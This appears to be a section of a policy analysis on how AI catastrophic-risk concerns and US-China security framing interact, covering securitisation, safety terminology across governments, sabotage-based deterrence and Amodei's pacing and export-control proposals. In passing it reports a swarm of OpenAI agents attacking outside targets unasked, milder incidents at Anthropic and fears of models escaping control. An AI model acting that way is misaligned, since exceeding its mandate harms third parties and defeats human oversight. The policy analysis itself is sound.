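Political scientists call this kind of change securitisation, the process by which people come to treat an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that someone with authority has to name a danger and what it could destroy, and an audience has to accept the claim. The theory is about whether the claim persuades people, so securitising an issue does not show whether the danger is real.

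### How the danger and the remedy change

A risk expert might warn that a very capable model could help someone make a pathogen or could escape its developer's control. On this view the danger comes from the model, so the obvious remedies are to test it, fix it or not build it. When the risk is restated as a national security problem, the danger comes from whoever might build, steal or use the model, such as a Chinese laboratory or a terrorist group. The usual remedies are then to keep the methods secret, deny the adversary chips or deter it with threats.

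These remedies suit theft and misuse much better than loss of control. If a model escapes from an American company, there is no foreign government to deter, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice the problem. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models shows the mismatch, because the government cut off foreigners but the fix was ordinary safety work. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*.

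Security language can also be used without naming an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based language, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from risk-based language, which identifies conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions. They coded 25 American texts from government, technical experts and the press, including Biden's 2023 safety order and Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. Passages they labelled "catastrophic" overlapped with "control" 41 times and "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". Passages labelled "adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and "regulation" once.

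The two arguments were therefore still mostly separate in these texts. The sample is small, though, and "control" could mean controlling an AI system or controlling exports. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk-based version because they think it leads to more lasting and cooperative policies, but their coding measures language and cannot show which policies work.

### What "safety" means in three sets of official texts

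In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official EU, US and Chinese AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then linked the terms into a network and looked for those with the most connections and those connected to other well-connected terms.

To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, then

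NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y).

A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with most connections | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms at the centre of the network | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
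| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States treats it as an engineering system whose failures companies should reduce, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They think these differences make it impossible to coordinate through technical adjustments alone.

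The American result is much weaker than the European one. If the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. The finding that Americans understand safety as robustness therefore seems to depend on one use of the word. By the same arithmetic, "health" appears about 65 times in the European texts and "stability" about nine times in the Chinese ones.

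The American texts also include Biden's safety order, which Trump revoked. None of the leading American terms concerns China, weapons or chips, so the comparison provides little evidence about Washington's security framing, which is stronger in documents such as the export rules.

The Chinese result matters more for diplomacy because *anquan* means both safety and security. American and Chinese officials could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" while one side is thinking of runaway models and the other of political unrest. Governments can work around this by agreeing on particular events. For example, an incident hotline requires a list of what to report, which the two sides can write without sharing a theory of safety.

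### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to restate catastrophic risk as a problem of military strategy is "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which warns about extinction from AI. Schmidt chaired NSCAI, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no major power would let a rival take sole control of superintelligence. If the rival succeeded, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control of the system, everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from rushing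 ahead. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen their own chip industries.

The proposal appeals to both groups because it could slow the most dangerous projects without a treaty or mutual trust. It also opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI, which Beijing would notice in advance and have strong reason to attack.

The strategy assumes that states can see a rival's project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, and stop it without starting a war. Each assumption is doubtful. Pruet and colleagues think outsiders may be unable to see advances inside a small data centre. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A state could also protect its project by spreading it over many sites. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would depend on an intelligence estimate of what a rival is about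 to build. American agencies once overestimated the future Soviet bomber force by several hundred aircraft, and a similar mistake could lead a state to attack a nuclear power.

A supporter can reply that sabotage only has to be likely enough to make rushing not worth the risk, and that this threshold depends on how much the state would gain from success. Suppose a state values success at 100 and a sabotaged attempt at -20. Rushing is worthwhile unless rivals have at least an 83% chance of stopping it. If the state values success at 1,000, they need a 98% chance. A more decisive technology gives rivals a stronger reason to carry out the threat but makes the threat less likely to deter.

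### Slowing down behind export controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines the two groups' concerns differently. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was advancing much faster because it now helped to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that slowing down by even a year or two and using the time for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

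His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, democratic governments and their companies would agree on limits, and those governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, in a sequel titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use a new model to build the next one. A government agency could also block a training run, a power Parekh calls something close to a licence to train.

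Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pass them, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Export controls are meant to lengthen that lead. Amodei wrote that controls and related measures could widen it significantly over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He supports the three chip bills before Congress.

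Denying China chips thus becomes a way to gain time for safety work. Security analysts who dislike delay can accept some of it if China is slower too, and the added time gives risk experts a reason to accept chip controls even if they dislike the race.

Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 chip controls and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, put the American lead at six to nine months in July 2026 (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China did not slow down, a six-month lead would cover two 90-day waits and a nine-month lead about four 60-day waits. That is far less than the year or two Amodei would like, so his plan needs a longer lead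 or slower Chinese progress.

Chan's evidence that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI weakens but does not refute the premise that China would overtake America if America slowed down. Chinese companies have stayed a few months behind the American frontier without a national AGI programme, and they could catch up with a slower America by continuing at their present speed.

They might not keep that speed, however. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and less to steal. Chhabra said that without distillation the American lead might have been 12 to 18 months. If half of China's progress came from copying and American companies stopped for six months, China would gain only about three months on them.

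This partly conflicts with the other half of Amodei's plan. If the United States stopped the copying, its lead would grow, but Chinese companies would no longer slow down when American ones did.

**Whether controls slow China.** Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Some Chinese executives agree that the shortage hurts. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business calling computing resources "the most severe problem", and DeepSeek's founder has made the same complaint. Executives may stress the shortage to win help from Beijing, but their remarks are consistent with the independent estimates of Chinese computing power.

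Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. More computing power can run more AI researchers and more AI workers across the economy, so the US could slow down, let the gap between models shrink, and still be stronger overall. The most serious weakness in the argument, which Parrack considers, is that export controls could fail during the slowdown, given the smuggling and renting of computing power abroad in recent years.

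Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, which describes OpenAI's swarm and admits that milder incidents happened at Anthropic. Bauschard also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese state well enough for China to dominate the democracies with drones. The two fears can apply to different stages of development, but they call for different remedies, because beating China would not bring an uncontrolled American system under control.

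**Whether the time would go to safety.** Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are costly, though much smaller than the ones Amodei wants written into law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that a company winning the race should not be the one to set its speed. Critics who worry about catastrophe think the plan asks too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the chip bills, based on what he knows of them, and accepts that America has room for reasonable precautions, but considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate".

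### Whether controls make Beijing less willing to agree

Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing rejected this at once. China's commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei asked for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

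Beijing's next steps were milder. Less than two weeks after the ministry's remarks, it agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Xi reached an understanding with Trump on military AI, four days after Washington announced new limits on renting chips. Controls have therefore not stopped China from making agreements that required few concessions from it.

China would give up a lot by accepting limits on how capable its AI may become. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development.

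Their proposal uses pressure on China differently from Amodei's. A threat gives Beijing a reason to agree only if agreeing would remove the threat. If the United States means to keep the controls and widen its lead whatever China does, China gains little by accepting limits. The chip bills could make this worse, because a president cannot easily trade away a ban that Congress has written into law. Supporters of controls can answer that a China with plenty of chips would have even less reason to negotiate, and that a government far behind may welcome limits on the country ahead. Both are reasonable guesses, and neither government has yet made an offer that would test them.

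Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. These positions are compatible if he thinks China will not agree or that nobody could verify compliance. In practice, his condition would let China block an American pause by refusing to join.

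### Where the two groups agree

The groups' members disagree among themselves, but most of them hold roughly these positions:

| Policy | Security analysts | Catastrophic-risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Many support them, to keep China behind | Many support them, to buy time |
| Security at AI companies | Yes, to stop Chinese theft | Yes, to stop any dangerous group from getting the models |
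| Testing of models | Yes, especially for hacking and weapons | Yes, and for loss of control, before companies use models internally |
| General pause | Mostly no, because China might pass | Many support one, some only if China joins |
| Agreements with China | Narrow ones, such as incident hotlines | Binding limits on development, with inspection |

The first three policies restrict rivals or make American companies more careful, so a security analyst can support them and still protect the American lead. A pause would give up some of that lead, and a binding agreement would require the United States to trust inspections of a rival.

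In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published by the defence think tank CNAS in November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers list loss of control as a catastrophic risk alongside automated cyberattacks and biological weapons. They want the government to make CAISI its lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. They also want agencies to rehearse their response to an AI accident and to discuss incident response with foreign governments, including adversaries.

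A risk expert could have written most of that list, but the justification is different. Egan and her co-authors argue that a disaster would turn the public against AI and ruin American progress, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. They therefore call risk management a prerequisite for progress. This makes safety attractive to an administration that wants to win the competition with China. But an argument based on American leadership would not settle whether to stop if a test showed that a model was too dangerous to build at all.

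The report is also evidence against the idea that security language always leads to secrecy and the naming of an enemy. Most of the measures it recommends would apply to an American company's model even if China did not exist. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, paid for the work, which may help explain why CNAS took up the question.

### Whether safety language serves the military

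Critics fear that the alliance mostly benefits the armed forces. If AI could destroy a country that lacks it, then giving it to the American military soon looks like a safety measure. Khlaaf and West make a version of this criticism when they object to the safety standards for military AI. The Chinese researcher Liu Shaoshan, whom Stan quotes, says that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

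Anthropic's own statements partly support the critics. Chhabra told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, and Anthropic has argued in a paper on 2028 that democracies must lead in deploying AI as well as developing it. Amodei's warning about Chinese drones also supports the case for the United States having its own.

The reply is that armed forces will use AI whatever safety experts say, so it is better to have people involved who insist on testing. Anthropic also accepted a serious dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how its models could be used, which a company that used safety only as a sales pitch would have avoided. None of the CNAS recommendations on whistleblowers, testing or accident response requires the military to buy more AI.

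The charge is stronger against officials than against most risk experts. The clearest example is Hegseth's AI strategy for the Pentagon, which puts speed ahead of alignment. A safety rule would be good evidence against the critics if it covered the Pentagon's systems as well as commercial ones, but an exemption for the Pentagon would show that the fear of catastrophe had restrained only companies and foreigners.
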